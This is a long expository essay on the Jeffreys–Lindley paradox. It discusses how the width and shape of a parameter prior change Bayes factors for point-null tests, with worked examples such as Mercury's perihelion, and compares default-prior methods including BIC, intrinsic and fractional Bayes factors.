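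The bound of K applies to an even spread over outcomes, not to an even spread over a parameter. Statisticians often describe a chance p by its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can be any real number. A prior that is uniform in the log-odds from −10 to 10 looks vague, but more than half of its mass lies on chances below 1% or above 99%. It therefore gives a low probability to any sequence of coin tosses that mixes heads and tails. A particular sequence with five of each favors a fair coin over this prior by about 12 to 1. If the range runs from −100 to 100, the ratio is about 120 to 1. Widening the range further increases the ratio without limit, even though there are only 1,024 possible sequences, because the prior concentrates on two extreme predictions, all heads and all tails.

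On an unbounded scale, widening the prior by a finite amount raises BF01 by a finite factor, which further data can offset. Once τ is well above s, making the prior ten times as wide multiplies BF01 by about 10, however many observations follow. If the true mean is a distance d from the null, each further observation lowers the natural logarithm of BF01 by about d²/(2σ²) on average. For a d of half a standard deviation, that is 0.125. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so about 18 further observations offset the tenfold widening. In practice, slightly more are needed because the factor of √n also grows a little.

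The number of extra observations needed to offset a wider prior grows only with the logarithm of the widening. For an effect of half a standard deviation, about 110 observations offset a prior a million times as wide. The number is also inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so for an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, it takes about 460 observations to offset even a tenfold widening. This supports Jeffreys's view that the range need not be known very accurately, if the effect is fairly large and more data are available. If no more data can be collected, the full penalty remains.

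### Even in the parameter or even in its logarithm

The penalty depends on how the prior spreads probability over a range, as well as on the range's width, and there is more than one way to spread it evenly. Suppose that a positive quantity lies between 0.01 and 100, and that an experiment then places it between 0.9 and 1.1. A prior uniform in the quantity gives that interval a probability of 0.2/99.99, or about 1 in 500. A prior uniform in the logarithm gives every tenfold range, such as 0.1 to 1 or 1 to 10, the same probability. It gives the measured interval a probability of ln(1.1/0.9)/ln(10,000), or about 1 in 46. The result would therefore favor a rival hypothesis that gave this interval a probability of 1 by about 500 to 1 over the first prior and about 46 to 1 over the second.

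| Allowed range | Probability of 0.9 to 1.1, uniform | Probability of 0.9 to 1.1, uniform in logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 46 |
| 0.01 to 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 57 |
| 0.000001 to 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 103 |

Raising the upper limit tenfold divides the marginal likelihood by 10 under the uniform prior and by 1.25 under the logarithmic prior. Lowering the lower limit has almost no effect under the uniform prior, but under the logarithmic prior each tenfold reduction lowers the marginal likelihood about as much as a tenfold increase in the upper limit does. A lower limit of zero would make the logarithmic prior improper, so its penalty is also unbounded, though it grows much more slowly than the uniform prior's.

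The logarithmic prior sometimes imposes a larger penalty than the uniform prior, because it puts less mass on large values. With a range from 0.01 to 1,000, a result above about 87 favours the uniform prior. Saying only that a quantity "could be anywhere up to 1,000" therefore doesn't determine the penalty, even if everyone accepts the limits.

The choice between the two also affects how the Bayes factor changes with sample size. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) looks for a prior that makes model comparison independent of sample size, and arrives at an improper prior that is uniform in the logarithm. Cutting this prior off at finite limits only delays the dependence. If z stays fixed as the sample grows, the estimate and its standard error shrink together. The prior density at the estimate rises by just enough to keep the Occam factor roughly constant,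 until the estimate approaches the lower cut-off.

### One paradox or two

Statisticians disagree about whether a widening prior and a growing sample produce separate paradoxes. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, Robert treats them as mathematically equivalent interpretations of one result. He takes a single observation and gives the alternative a prior variance n times the variance of that observation. The Bayes factor is then identical to the one for n observations with the unit-information prior, so n can be interpreted as either the sample size or the scale of the prior.

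The formula for a normal mean supports him, since it contains only z and τ/s. A prior with τ = 10σ and 100 observations gives the same τ/s as a prior with τ = σ and 10,000 observations, so if z is 2.5 in both cases, BF01 is 4.4 in both.

Lovric insists there are two phenomena and proposes the name "Bartlett's Anomaly" for the one with fixed data. He objects to a 1993 article in which Robert defined the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox as the acceptance of a point null whenever the prior variance goes to infinity. Lovric's main evidence is that Lindley's equation contains the sample size and the significance level but no prior variance. This is good evidence of what Lindley was studying, although the prior variance was missing only because Lindley had made a mistake. Robert's later article also says that Lindley never spelled out the difficulty with improper priors, so he and Lovric agree on much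 of the history.

Other sources vary in how they use these names. Berger and Sellke use "Lindley's paradox" for a growing sample with a fixed prior. Shafer (1982) introduces the paradox as a disagreement between a significance test and a Bayesian analysis that gives the alternative a diffuse distribution. Bowater names Bartlett's and Lindley's paradoxes separately. A blog post, *Dennis Lindley's Second Paradox*, describes the slip Bartlett pointed out as inconsequential. That is fair for a growing sample, but with fixed data the omitted length produces the entire effect.

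Lovric has the better practical case for giving the two problems separate names, because solving one may not solve the other. A proper prior with a fixed width prevents the infinite penalty that Bartlett described, but *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox But Were Afraid to Ask* notes that the growing-sample paradox arises at any non-zero width that does not shrink as the sample grows.

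The two also differ in what a researcher can control. A researcher can't hold z fixed while collecting more data, but can widen the prior after seeing the result. Lovric warns that this makes it possible to "prove" any null hypothesis, a practice he calls "posterior probability hacking". For the result at z = 2.5, a prior about 430 standard errors wide is enough to give the null a posterior probability of 95% if the prior odds are even.

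## The view that the penalty is deserved

Jeffreys thought that an alternative hypothesis should lose support if it allows a wide range of values. On this view, neither paradox is a fault in the Bayes factor, because a hypothesis that allows almost any value gets little support from including one that fits the data.

### An allowance for selection

In a passage from *Theory of Probability* that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, Jeffreys points out that the null specifies a single value while the alternative specifies only a range. If we pick the best-fitting value in the range, we must allow for having selected it, and averaging over the prior does this. Suppose the alternative allows any value in a range 100 standard errors long, centred on zero, with all values equally probable. The probability of an estimate within one standard error of zero is then 2% under the alternative and 68% under the null,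 so that result favours the null by 34 to 1. The probability of an estimate between four and five standard errors from zero, in either direction, is also 2% under the alternative but only about 0.006% under the null, so that result favours the alternative by about 320 to 1. Whichever hypothesis is true, something improbable may have happened, and Jeffreys's rule is to adopt "the less remarkable coincidence".

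In 1953 he compared the correction to a familiar habit: "we reasonably discount an exceptional result if we have looked specially hard for one". Eddington did this when he dismissed the anomaly in Venus's orbit because it was only the largest of 15. A range 100 standard errors long contains roughly 100 values that we could tell apart with the data, so choosing the best of them is also a search for an exceptional result.

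Without a correction of this kind, no data could ever support a null hypothesis. Jeffreys illustrated this with a breeding experiment that produced 459 offspring of one type and 137 of the other, where Mendel's 3:1 rule predicts 447 and 149. The observed ratio necessarily fits the data better than 3:1, with a likelihood 1.9 times as high. But if the alternative gives every proportion from 0 to 1 the same prior density, the data favour the 3:1 rule by about 12 to 1. Jeffreys said that a geneticist would predict the next experiment from 3:1, not from 459:137, and that doing so would lead to more correct inferences. Someone who always preferred the estimated value would have to admit a new parameter for every observation and end up with "a mere catalogue".

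Support for the null is still hard to obtain with the correction. With the same uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, it takes 80 heads and 80 tails to favour a fair coin by 10 to 1, while seven heads in a row are more than enough to give 10 to 1 against it.

A milder correction would let the prior narrow in proportion to the standard error, as Bartlett proposed in 1957. Wagenmakers and Ly object that the null could then never become well supported. If the alternative's prior is always three standard errors wide, BF01 can't exceed 3.2, however many observations agree with the null. Jeffreys had already rejected the idea in 1937 because it implies that a real effect is as likely to exceed the standard error when that error is tiny as when it is large, which he called absurd.

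Robert defends the penalty in its most extreme form. In *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* he considers a prior so diffuse that almost none of its mass lies near the null or near any value that fits the data. He argues that someone with that prior is completely undecided about what the alternative says, and so could not and should not choose it. They have no specific alternative to prefer, whereas the null value is being considered for a reason. He adds that a Bayesian who rejects the null must then work with the alternative, so the alternative needs to be a realistic model.

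This is a good reason to refuse the comparison, and Robert concludes that nobody should use improper priors to test a point null. It is a weaker reason for choosing the null. A researcher may have no idea how large an effect is and still have excellent evidence that it isn't zero, such as an estimate 20 standard errors from zero. Even then, an infinitely wide prior would give the null a posterior probability of 1.

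### Mercury's perihelion

The defenders' best historical case comes from astronomy. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances a little with each revolution. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers could explain all but about 43 arc-seconds per century of this motion (an arc-second is 1/3,600 of a degree). Some proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, or a ring of matter around the Sun. Others suggested that the Sun was slightly flattened, or that the exponent in Newton's law of gravitation was not exactly 2. Each proposal had at least one quantity its supporters could adjust to fit the observations. General relativity, which Einstein announced in 1915, had no such quantity and predicted a definite figure.

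Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, compare relativity with "fudged" Newtonian gravity. (William Jefferys is an astronomer, not to be confused with Harold Jeffreys.) Their data come from Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer who rejected relativity and believed in the ring of matter. In 1921 Poor gave the unexplained motion as 41.6 arc-seconds per century, with a probable error of 1.4 (a standard error of about 2.0), and Einstein's prediction as 42.9.

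Relativity is the point null here, since it fixes the value at 42.9. For the adjustable theory, Jefferys and Berger use a normal prior with its centre at zero, because large departures from Newton were less believable than small ones. They set its standard deviation at 50. An effect that moved Mercury's perihelion by 100 arc-seconds per century would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice. Combining the prior with the measurement error gives a standard deviation of 50.04, and the Bayes factor is

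$$\mathrm{BF01}=\frac{\dfrac{1}{2.0}\,\exp\!\left[-\dfrac{(41.6-42.9)^2}{2\times 2.0^2}\right]}{\dfrac{1}{50.04}\,\exp\!\left[-\dfrac{41.6^2}{2\times 50.04^2}\right]}\approx 28.6$$

Poor's own figures therefore favour relativity by 28.6 to 1. Both theories can account for the observation, and the adjustable one can match it exactly. If it were scored by its best fit, it would beat relativity by 1.2 to 1, so relativity's lead comes entirely from the averaging.

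The table repeats the calculation for other prior widths.

| Prior width, arc-seconds per century | BF01 in favour of relativity |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 |
| 20 | 69 |
| 41.6 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 28.6 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 500 | 203 |
| 5,000 | 2,000 |

Making the original prior ten times as wide raises the Bayes factor from 28.6 to 203. The increase is about sevenfold rather than tenfold because the original prior's density at 41.6, some way from its centre, is only 71% of its peak. A further tenfold widening multiplies the factor by ten. Narrow priors also do badly, but because they predict almost no anomaly.

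Jefferys and Berger admit that a width of 50 seems "rather arbitrary", and they chose it long after everyone knew the answer. To address this, they calculate the lowest Bayes factor in favour of relativity that any width could give, which is 27.76. The measurement is 20.8 standard errors from zero, so a normal prior centred on zero has to be wide to reach it, which lowers its density. They also show that the Bayes factor favours relativity by at least 15 to 1 for any prior, normal or not, that is symmetric about zero and decreases on both sides. The prior that comes closest to this limit is roughly uniform between −46 and 46.

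Their lower limit assumes a symmetric prior, an assumption they make only for theories that could move the perihelion in either direction. A theory that allowed only an advance would put its whole prior on the positive side, which would double the density there and halve the penalty. The 28.6 would fall to about 14 and the lower limit to about 7.5. Relativity would still be ahead, so any reasonable prior favors it, but by how much is far less certain, since changing the prior's width alone can move the result from Kass and Raftery's "strong" to "very strong".

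### The parameter prior as part of the theory

The width of 50 came from what astronomers knew about other planets, so it was a statement about gravity as well as a statistical setting. The psychologist Wolf Vanpaemel makes a similar, more general argument in *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* (2010). He considers the Bayes factor's sensitivity to the parameter prior a merit, though critics often object that it is far more sensitive than other measures. He argues that the parameters in a psychological model stand for psychological variables, and that there is often theory about those variables, which the range and shape of the prior can express. A measure that was not sensitive to the prior would therefore ignore part of the theory.

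Suppose two theories describe the effect of practice on reaction time with the same equation. Under the first, practice could speed people up or slow them down, and the prior is normal with a width of 10 standard errors. Under the second, practice can only speed them up, so the prior drops half of the first one and doubles the density of the rest. If the data show a speed-up of 2.5 standard errors, BF01 is 0.46 against the first theory and 0.23 against the second, so the data support the second theory twice as strongly. If they show a slowdown of the same size, BF01 is still 0.46 against the first theory but 35 against the second. A measure based only on the equation would give the two theories the same score in both cases.

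*We often know more than we think*, a Psychonomic Society post on work by Lee and Vanpaemel, describes the gain in similar terms. An informative prior narrows the range of a model's predictions, which makes the theory less flexible and easier to falsify.

There is also a mathematical reason to want this sensitivity to the prior. A Bayes factor comes out the same whether one analyses the data all at once, in batches or one observation at a time, and *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* attributes this to the factor's dependence on the prior. Suppose a coin lands heads twice, and one hypothesis says it is fair while the other gives its chance of heads a uniform prior from 0 to 1. Two heads have a probability of 1/4 under the first hypothesis and 1/3 under the second, so the Bayes factor is 4/3 in favour of the second. In a toss-by-toss analysis, the first head has a probability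 of 1/2 under both hypotheses, which gives a factor of 1. But it shifts the second hypothesis's distribution towards high chances of heads, so the next head has a probability of 2/3 under that hypothesis and 1/2 under the first. That gives a factor of 4/3, and the product of the two factors is also 4/3. Using the original uniform prior again for the second toss would make both factors 1, and their product would no longer match the 4/3 from analysing the tosses together.

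### Whose range it is

All these arguments depend on the range belonging to the hypothesis under test. In an example from Jefferys and Berger, it clearly does. The compiler of a table of sines works out 1,000 entries to five decimal places and rounds them to four. About 100 of them end in 5, and the compiler rounds each of these up or down at random. If a rival table has the same pattern of rounding, that pattern is about 10³⁰ times as probable under the hypothesis of copying as under the hypothesis of independent work. The hypothesis of independent work is penalized this much because it allows any of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, a number that follows from the random roundings and that nobody had to choose.

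Eddington could likewise count his 15 quantities, and a proportion in a breeding experiment has to lie between 0 and 1. An effect size often has no such limits, so the number of values that the alternative "searched" depends on whoever set the prior. If the proponents of an effect set it, they have little reason to object to a penalty for possibilities they wanted to keep open. If an analyst chose the width for convenience, or an opponent chose it, the coincidence that Jeffreys found remarkable may be one that no proponent's theory implied. Vanpaemel's defence has the same limit, since it applies only where there is a theory for the prior to express, and so does not cover a default width. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* reports that the recommended defaults usually bias the Bayes factor for or against the null.

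The Mercury case shows how much an opponent's choice of range can affect the Bayes factor. With a width of 500, about 84% of the adjustable theory's prior lies on shifts of more than 100 arc-seconds, which observations of the other planets had already ruled out. Truncating the prior at 100 in either direction and renormalizing it reduces the Bayes factor from 203 to 32. The remaining factor of 6.3 comes from those earlier observations. Relativity was certain to pass that test, since 42.9 is below 100, while the wide prior gave the adjustable theory only a 16% chance of passing. The full 203 is correct for someone who held the wide prior before learning anything about the other planets. But a critic who has already lowered the prior odds on the adjustable theory because of those planets, and then applies the full factor of 203, counts the same evidence twice.

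Jeffreys made the assumption explicit in a further argument. If half of all the effects under test are zero and the rest follow the alternative's prior, then accepting whichever hypothesis the Bayes factor favours produces the fewest mistakes in total. He claimed only that this was the best expectation to start from, not that the world matches it.

If the real effects have a standard deviation of 10 standard errors, the rule makes a mistake in about 10% of cases with a prior of that width and in about 12% with a prior ten times too wide. The wider prior produces fewer false alarms but misses 24% of real effects instead of 17%. A badly chosen prior range therefore does little harm when the only question is which hypothesis to accept, but it distorts the Bayes factor as a measure of evidence. For estimates anywhere near the null, BF01 is about ten times too large, and so are the posterior odds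 calculated from it.

Wagenmakers and Ly answer the complaint about range by pointing out that one can always say, after an estimate near zero, that the prior was too wide. If that excuse were acceptable, data could never count against an alternative. Proponents who want a smaller penalty can state a narrower range before the experiment and accept the risk that brings. Jeffreys thought they would usually have grounds to do this, because the mere suggestion that a parameter is zero implies "some presumption that it is fairly small". He also put the burden of proof on whoever advocates the more complicated hypothesis.

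The reply works only against proponents who accepted a range before the experiment and disowned it after seeing the result. Those who never accepted the range would have made the same objection before the experiment. To tell the two groups apart, one needs to know who set the width of the range and when.

The data can help a little when the range is disputed. *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* compares a sceptic's null hypothesis with the hypotheses of three proponents, each with a different prior. The data favour the null over the conservative proponent's hypothesis by 5.0 to 1 and over the optimistic one's by 26.2 to 1. Dividing the second figure by the first removes the null from the comparison and shows that the data favour the conservative prior over the optimistic one by 5.3 to 1. Supporters of an adjustable theory of Mercury's orbit could have answered an opponent in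 the same way, since Poor's measurement was about seven times as probable under a width of 50 as under a width of 500.

But by the same comparison, a width of 41.6 would score higher than both, and a prior concentrated on the measured value would score higher still. Choosing a prior by its score after seeing the result is the selection that Jeffreys wanted to correct for, so the comparison is fair only between ranges stated beforehand. If nobody stated a range beforehand, Robert's demand for a realistic alternative applies to the critic too. A critic who cannot say why the effect might have been as large as the prior allows has no realistic alternative to compare with the null.

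## The view that a rule or a theory must set the width

A test of a point null needs a prior width even when nobody has stated a range in advance. Some statisticians want a general rule to supply a default prior, so that two analysts with the same data report the same Bayes factor. Others think only knowledge of the case can supply the width. The statistician James Berger has taken both positions. In a 1987 article that Cousins quotes, he and a co-author wrote that for a precise hypothesis there is "*clearly* no objective Bayesian analysis", but he has since helped devise some of the best-known rules.

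To see how much the rules differ, suppose 100 measurements with a known standard deviation σ have an average 0.25σ from the null value. The standard error is 0.1σ, so z is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.012. With a normal prior centred on the null value, BF01 can be as low as 0.18, and the data favour the null once τ passes the flip point of 2.26σ.

### The information in one observation

The unit-information prior sets τ equal to σ, which gives a BF01 of 0.46, or 2.2 to 1 in favour of the alternative. Jeffreys had suggested σ as the scale because nothing else in the problem could set one. Later statisticians justified the choice on the grounds that the prior then carries as much information as one observation, hence its name. In regression, the same idea leads to a prior whose variance appears to grow with the sample size. Robert expects some Bayesians to object to that, but he points out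 in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that the prior is equivalent to an imaginary sample of one observation.

The prior needs a centre as well as a width. *BIC extensions for order-constrained model selection* (2018) centres it on the null value, in line with Jeffreys's presumption that an effect is fairly small if anyone thought it might be zero.

Many researchers use this prior without knowing it, through the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. A model's BIC is −2 ln L + k ln n, where L is the likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values and k is the number of free parameters. *The Pearson Bayes factor* (2020) gives the approximation

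$$\mathrm{BF01}\approx\exp\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{BIC}(H_1)-\mathrm{BIC}(H_0)}{2}\right]$$

In the test of a mean, the alternative has one more free parameter than the null, and its best fit lowers −2 ln L by z². The right-hand side is therefore √n × e^(−z²/2), which is 0.44 for the data above. Researchers like the method because it needs no integration, and for common designs a reader can apply it to an article's published summary statistics.

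*Approximate Bayes factors for unit root testing* (2021), which applies the BIC to financial time series, lists not having to specify a full prior as an advantage, but acknowledges that the approximation's error generally does not shrink as the sample grows. This error is constant on the logarithmic scale, so it multiplies the Bayes factor by a constant. The statistician Adrian Raftery showed that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the analyst's prior is the unit-information prior. The BIC therefore approximates the Bayes factor of someone who holds roughly that prior. With a prior ten times as wide, the BF01 from these data would be 4.4, and the BIC would be wrong by a factor of ten at any sample size.

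The rule also depends on what counts as one observation. Suppose a laboratory takes 10,000 readings and stores them as 100 averages of 100 readings each. An analyst who treats each average as an observation has n = 100 and a BF01 of 0.46, which favors the alternative. An analyst who uses the raw readings has n = 10,000, and each reading is ten times as noisy as an average. The estimate and its standard error are the same, but the prior is ten times as wide and BF01 is 4.4, which favors the null. Raftery called the definition of n an "important ambiguity" and gave recommendations for particular cases. Cousins adds that in some experiments the standard error is not based on any number of observations.

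### The Cauchy default

For normally distributed measurements, Jeffreys preferred a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than a normal distribution. It has no standard deviation, so its width is given by a scale, the distance from the centre within which half of the probability lies. A Cauchy prior with a scale of σ puts about 20% of its probability on means more than 3σ from the null, compared with 0.3% for a normal prior with τ = σ. Arnold Zellner and Aloysius Siow extended Jeffreys's prior to regression in 1980. In 2009 Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues adapted it for the t-test, and the statistical packages JASP and BayesFactor now use it with a default scale of 0.707σ.

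On the data above, BF01 is 0.59 with Jeffreys's scale and 0.44 with the packages' scale. The heavy tails have little effect here because the estimate is close to the centre, where the height of the curve depends mainly on the scale. Lovric quotes a 2016 article in which Robert complained that wanting heavy tails determines the prior's shape but leaves its scale arbitrary. A scale of 0.707σ means that an effect, if there is one, has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.707 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.5 standard deviations a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so this prior gives half its probability to effects that are at least nearly large.

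*Closed-form approximations of the two-sample Pearson Bayes factor* (2023) describes another default prior, from a different family. The prior's developers recommend a setting that gives it tails like those of a Cauchy distribution, as Jeffreys had advised. With this family, the Bayes factor can be computed without numerical integration, which is more convenient but does not justify the scale.

### Spending an observation

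A flat prior over the whole real line is useless for testing a point null because its height is arbitrary, but combining it with a little data turns it into a proper distribution. The intrinsic Bayes factor, which James Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced in 1996, does this with a small part of the data, called the training sample, and uses the resulting distribution as the prior for the rest. *Bayesian model selection* (2021), which applies the method to the fundamental physical constants, describes this as sacrificing part of the data to estimation. The training sample should be as small as possible, since the purpose is to compare models.

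For a normal mean with known variance, one observation is enough. If it lies at a distance x from the null value, it turns the flat prior into a normal distribution centred on that observation with standard deviation σ. The remaining 99 observations then give

$$\mathrm{BF01}=\frac{\sigma}{s}\,e^{-z^2/2}\,e^{x^2/2\sigma^2}=0.44\,e^{x^2/2\sigma^2}$$

A training observation exactly on the null value gives a BF01 of 0.44. An observation 1σ away gives 0.72, and one 2σ away gives 3.2, which favours the null. If the observations are normally distributed, about a fifth of them would reverse the conclusion. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) points out that the method removes the dependence on the arbitrary constant but makes the result depend on the choice of training sample.

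Berger and Pericchi proposed averaging over all possible training samples. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) describes the arithmetic and geometric versions, and others use the median. For these data, averaging the Bayes factor for the alternative over the 100 possible training observations gives a BF01 of about 0.63 with the arithmetic mean, 0.75 with the geometric mean and 0.56 with the median. The differences are small, but the analyst still has to choose which average to use.

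Berger and Pericchi (2004), in *Training samples in objective Bayesian model selection*, check whether such a method is sensible by looking for its intrinsic prior, the ordinary prior that would give nearly the same Bayes factor in large samples. They imagine that the null generates a training sample, update the flat prior on that sample, and average the result over all the samples the null could have generated. For a normal mean, the imaginary observation has variance σ² around the null value, and the updated distribution has variance σ² around that observation. The intrinsic prior is therefore normal and centred on the null, with variance 2σ² and a width of 1.41σ. Using this prior directly also gives a BF01 of 0.63. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) gives the arithmetic version a special status because of this correspondence.

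The smallest training sample is not always adequate. Berger and Pericchi give examples with censored observations, such as a lifetime known only to have exceeded the length of the study. If lifetimes follow an exponential distribution and the prior on the failure rate is the usual improper one, a censored observation alone does not make that prior proper. Every minimal training sample must therefore be an observed failure, and observed failures are systematically the shorter lifetimes. Berger and Pericchi show that the intrinsic prior can then be badly behaved or even improper. They propose several better ways of drawing training samples but say they could not define an optimal one, so the method still requires judgement, though they expect it to require far less than a fully subjective analysis.

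The method can also favour one model when the sample is small. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) reports simulations comparing two distributions for counts, the Poisson and the geometric. When the data came from a Poisson distribution, intrinsic Bayes factors almost always identified it. When the data came from a geometric distribution, the method chose the Poisson more often than not for some parameter values, although more data reduced the errors.

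### Spending a fraction of everything

Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor, published in 1995, avoids the choice of training sample by using a small fraction b of the information in every observation. It raises the whole likelihood to the power b, calculates a Bayes factor from that weakened likelihood, and divides the full Bayes factor by the result. The arbitrary height of the flat prior appears in both and cancels. For a normal mean the answer is

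$$\mathrm{BF01}=\frac{1}{\sqrt b}\,e^{-(1-b)z^2/2}$$

With b = 1/100, the equivalent of one observation, BF01 is 0.45.

This formula is identical to the ordinary Bayes factor with a normal prior of width s√(1/b − 1), so choosing the fraction amounts to choosing the width. A fraction of 1/100 gives a width of 9.95 standard errors, almost exactly σ. A fraction of 1/10 gives a width of three standard errors and lowers BF01 to 0.19. *Generalization of Jeffreys' divergence based priors for Bayesian hypothesis testing* (2008) follows a recommendation by Berger and Pericchi to set b to m/n, where m is the size of the minimal training sample. For a normal mean in a large sample, this choice gives the unit-information prior again. These methods all rely on the information in about one observation, so their agreement supports a width near σ less strongly than it seems to.

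The choice of the fraction b also determines whether the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox remains. If b is 1/n, BF01 at a fixed z still grows as √n. If b is 1/10 at every sample size, BF01 depends only on z, and the paradox disappears.

### Letting the width shrink

A constant fraction has the same effect as Bartlett's 1957 proposal to make τ proportional to 1/√n. The British statistician David Cox supported the idea in 2006, arguing that in most cases where a test is worth doing, the null is either very nearly true or fairly close to the true value. He also argued that a prior with much of its mass far from the null, relative to the information in the data, is usually unrealistic. The economist Edward Leamer had similarly complained that a lump of probability on one value and a diffuse spread elsewhere is "a peculiar and unlikely blend of knowledge and ignorance".

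These arguments support a narrow prior, but not one that narrows as the sample grows. A better reason for narrowing it is that researchers often choose the sample size to suit the effect they expect. Someone who plans a trial to have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level is assuming a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The sample size is then evidence about the effect, and a width of around three standard errors is reasonable. The sample size provides no such evidence when a company analyses every user it has or a researcher inherits a large database.

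The main drawback is that support for the null can never exceed 3.2 to 1 when τ is three standard errors. The rule also makes the prior, which is a claim about the world, depend on the size of the study. The prior puts typical effects at about 0.3σ with 100 observations and about 0.003σ with a million. Two teams studying the same drug would hold different priors about it because one could afford more patients. Cousins reports that others have explored shrinking priors but that none of this work has led to a standard.

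### Moving the prior odds instead

If a wider prior multiplies BF01 by ten, the analyst could divide the prior odds on the null by ten to leave the posterior unchanged. Robert proposed a rule of this kind in 1993. It sets the prior odds on the null equal to the alternative's prior density at the null value, which falls as the prior widens. The table treats the estimate as a single observation whose standard deviation is the standard error.

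| τ/s | BF01 at z = 2.5 | Robert's prior odds on the null | Posterior probability of the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1 to 25 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 4.4 | 1 to 251 | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 1 to 2,507 | 1.7% |

The Bayes factor changes by a factor of nearly 100, but the posterior probability hardly changes. The posterior probability is also close to the p-value of 1.2%, a similarity Robert noted in his results generally.

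Robert later called the construction flawed. A probability density can take any value at a single point without changing the probability of any interval, so a rule that depends on the density at one point depends on something the prior does not determine. Requiring the density to be continuous would fix its value there, though Robert thinks this remains controversial. He still believes statisticians should use the freedom to choose prior odds when improper priors cause trouble.

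For an ordinary smooth prior, the objection is a technicality. A more practical difficulty is that the height of a density depends on the unit of measurement. If the unit is σ instead of the standard error, the same rule gives the null a posterior of about 15% on these data. Using the standard error avoids an arbitrary unit, but then the null's prior probability falls as the sample grows. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that Jeffreys rejected this in 1937, calling it absurd for the prior probability of a zero value to vary with the number of observations. Villa and Walker add that as the width goes to infinity, the rule takes the null's prior probability to zero but leaves it with a positive posterior, which no data should be able to produce.

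Their own version measures what would be lost by discarding the alternative if it were true. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Its average over the alternative's prior is τ²/2, where τ is the prior's width in standard errors. They then set the prior odds in favour of the alternative at exp(τ²/2). As the width grows, both the prior and the posterior probability of the null go to zero, which removes the inconsistency they found in Robert's rule. But a vaguer alternative is then more probable before any data, and its prior odds grow far faster than the penalty on width. At τ = 10, they are about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 against the null.

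Villa and Walker choose the width τ so that the posterior probability of a true null falls below 5% in exactly 5% of samples. They print a width of 0.44, which cannot be right because it gives the null a posterior of about 42% at z = 1.96, rather than 5%. Their equations give about 2.1 standard errors, which is not a large width. With that width, the prior odds are about 9 to 1 against the null, BF01 at z = 2.5 is 0.18, and the null's posterior is 1.9%. The test rejects the null exactly when a 5% significance test would, and Villa and Walker conclude that "Bayes makes no contribution to this problem". Their solution offers little to anyone who wants a Bayes factor because it measures evidence differently from a p-value.

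### A prior indifferent to sample size

The physicist Andrew Fowlie changed the shape of the parameter prior and left the prior odds alone. In *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, he proposed a prior that is uniform in the logarithm of the effect, cut off at a smallest and a largest effect to make it proper.

BF01 for the 100 measurements is 0.40 with limits of 0.1σ and 10σ in either direction, and 0.61 with limits of 0.01σ and 100σ. Extending the range tenfold at each end increases the Bayes factor by only half, whereas making a normal prior ten times as wide raises it from 0.46 to 4.4. The cut-off prior delays the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox until the estimate approaches the lower limit. If z stays at 2.5 as the sample grows, the estimate shrinks to a lower limit of 0.1σ at 625 observations and to one of 0.01σ at 62,500.

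Fowlie also shows that if the limits widen in step, the null's advantage stays finite. BF01 cannot exceed 4 in the limit, and it tends to 2. The penalty is limited because, as the lower limit approaches zero, half of the prior moves onto effects too small for these data to distinguish from none, where the alternative makes the same prediction as the null. Fowlie advises taking the limits from the largest and smallest realistic effects in the problem at hand, which requires knowledge of the subject.

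### Priors from theories and earlier studies

Dennis Lindley objected to defaults in general. According to Cousins, he complained that statisticians who derive priors from formulas get lost in the Greek letters and forget what they stand for. A default scale of σ depends on how noisy the measurements are, which may have nothing to do with how large an effect could be. If a laboratory buys an instrument with half the noise, the default prior on the effect becomes half as wide, although the laboratory has learned nothing about the effect. The textbook author Peter Lee finds it reasonable to make τ proportional to σ but sees no convincing argument for any particular value.

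The alternative is to elicit the prior, deriving it from a theory, earlier results or expert judgement. The width of 50 arc-seconds per century for Mercury's orbit came from observations of other planets. An elicited prior need not be centred on the null value, so it can yield much stronger evidence for or against a theory than a default prior can. Suppose a theory had predicted an effect of 0.3σ, give or take 0.1σ. The 100 measurements would then favour the theory over the null by 15 to 1, compared with at most 5.5 to 1 under any normal prior centred on the null. If the theory had predicted 0.8σ with the same uncertainty, the same data would favour the null by about 120 to 1. Both Bayes factors test the theory's prediction, whereas the unit-information prior gives 0.46 whatever the theory predicted.

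In medical trials, earlier results can supply a prior, but a default may still be needed alongside them. Some trials recruit few control patients and supplement them with data from earlier trials. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, study a prior that mixes a part based on the earlier trials with a vague part, which is meant to receive most of the weight if the new control patients differ from the earlier ones. The data shift the weight between the two parts according to how well each predicted the new patients' average, which is effectively a Bayes factor comparison.

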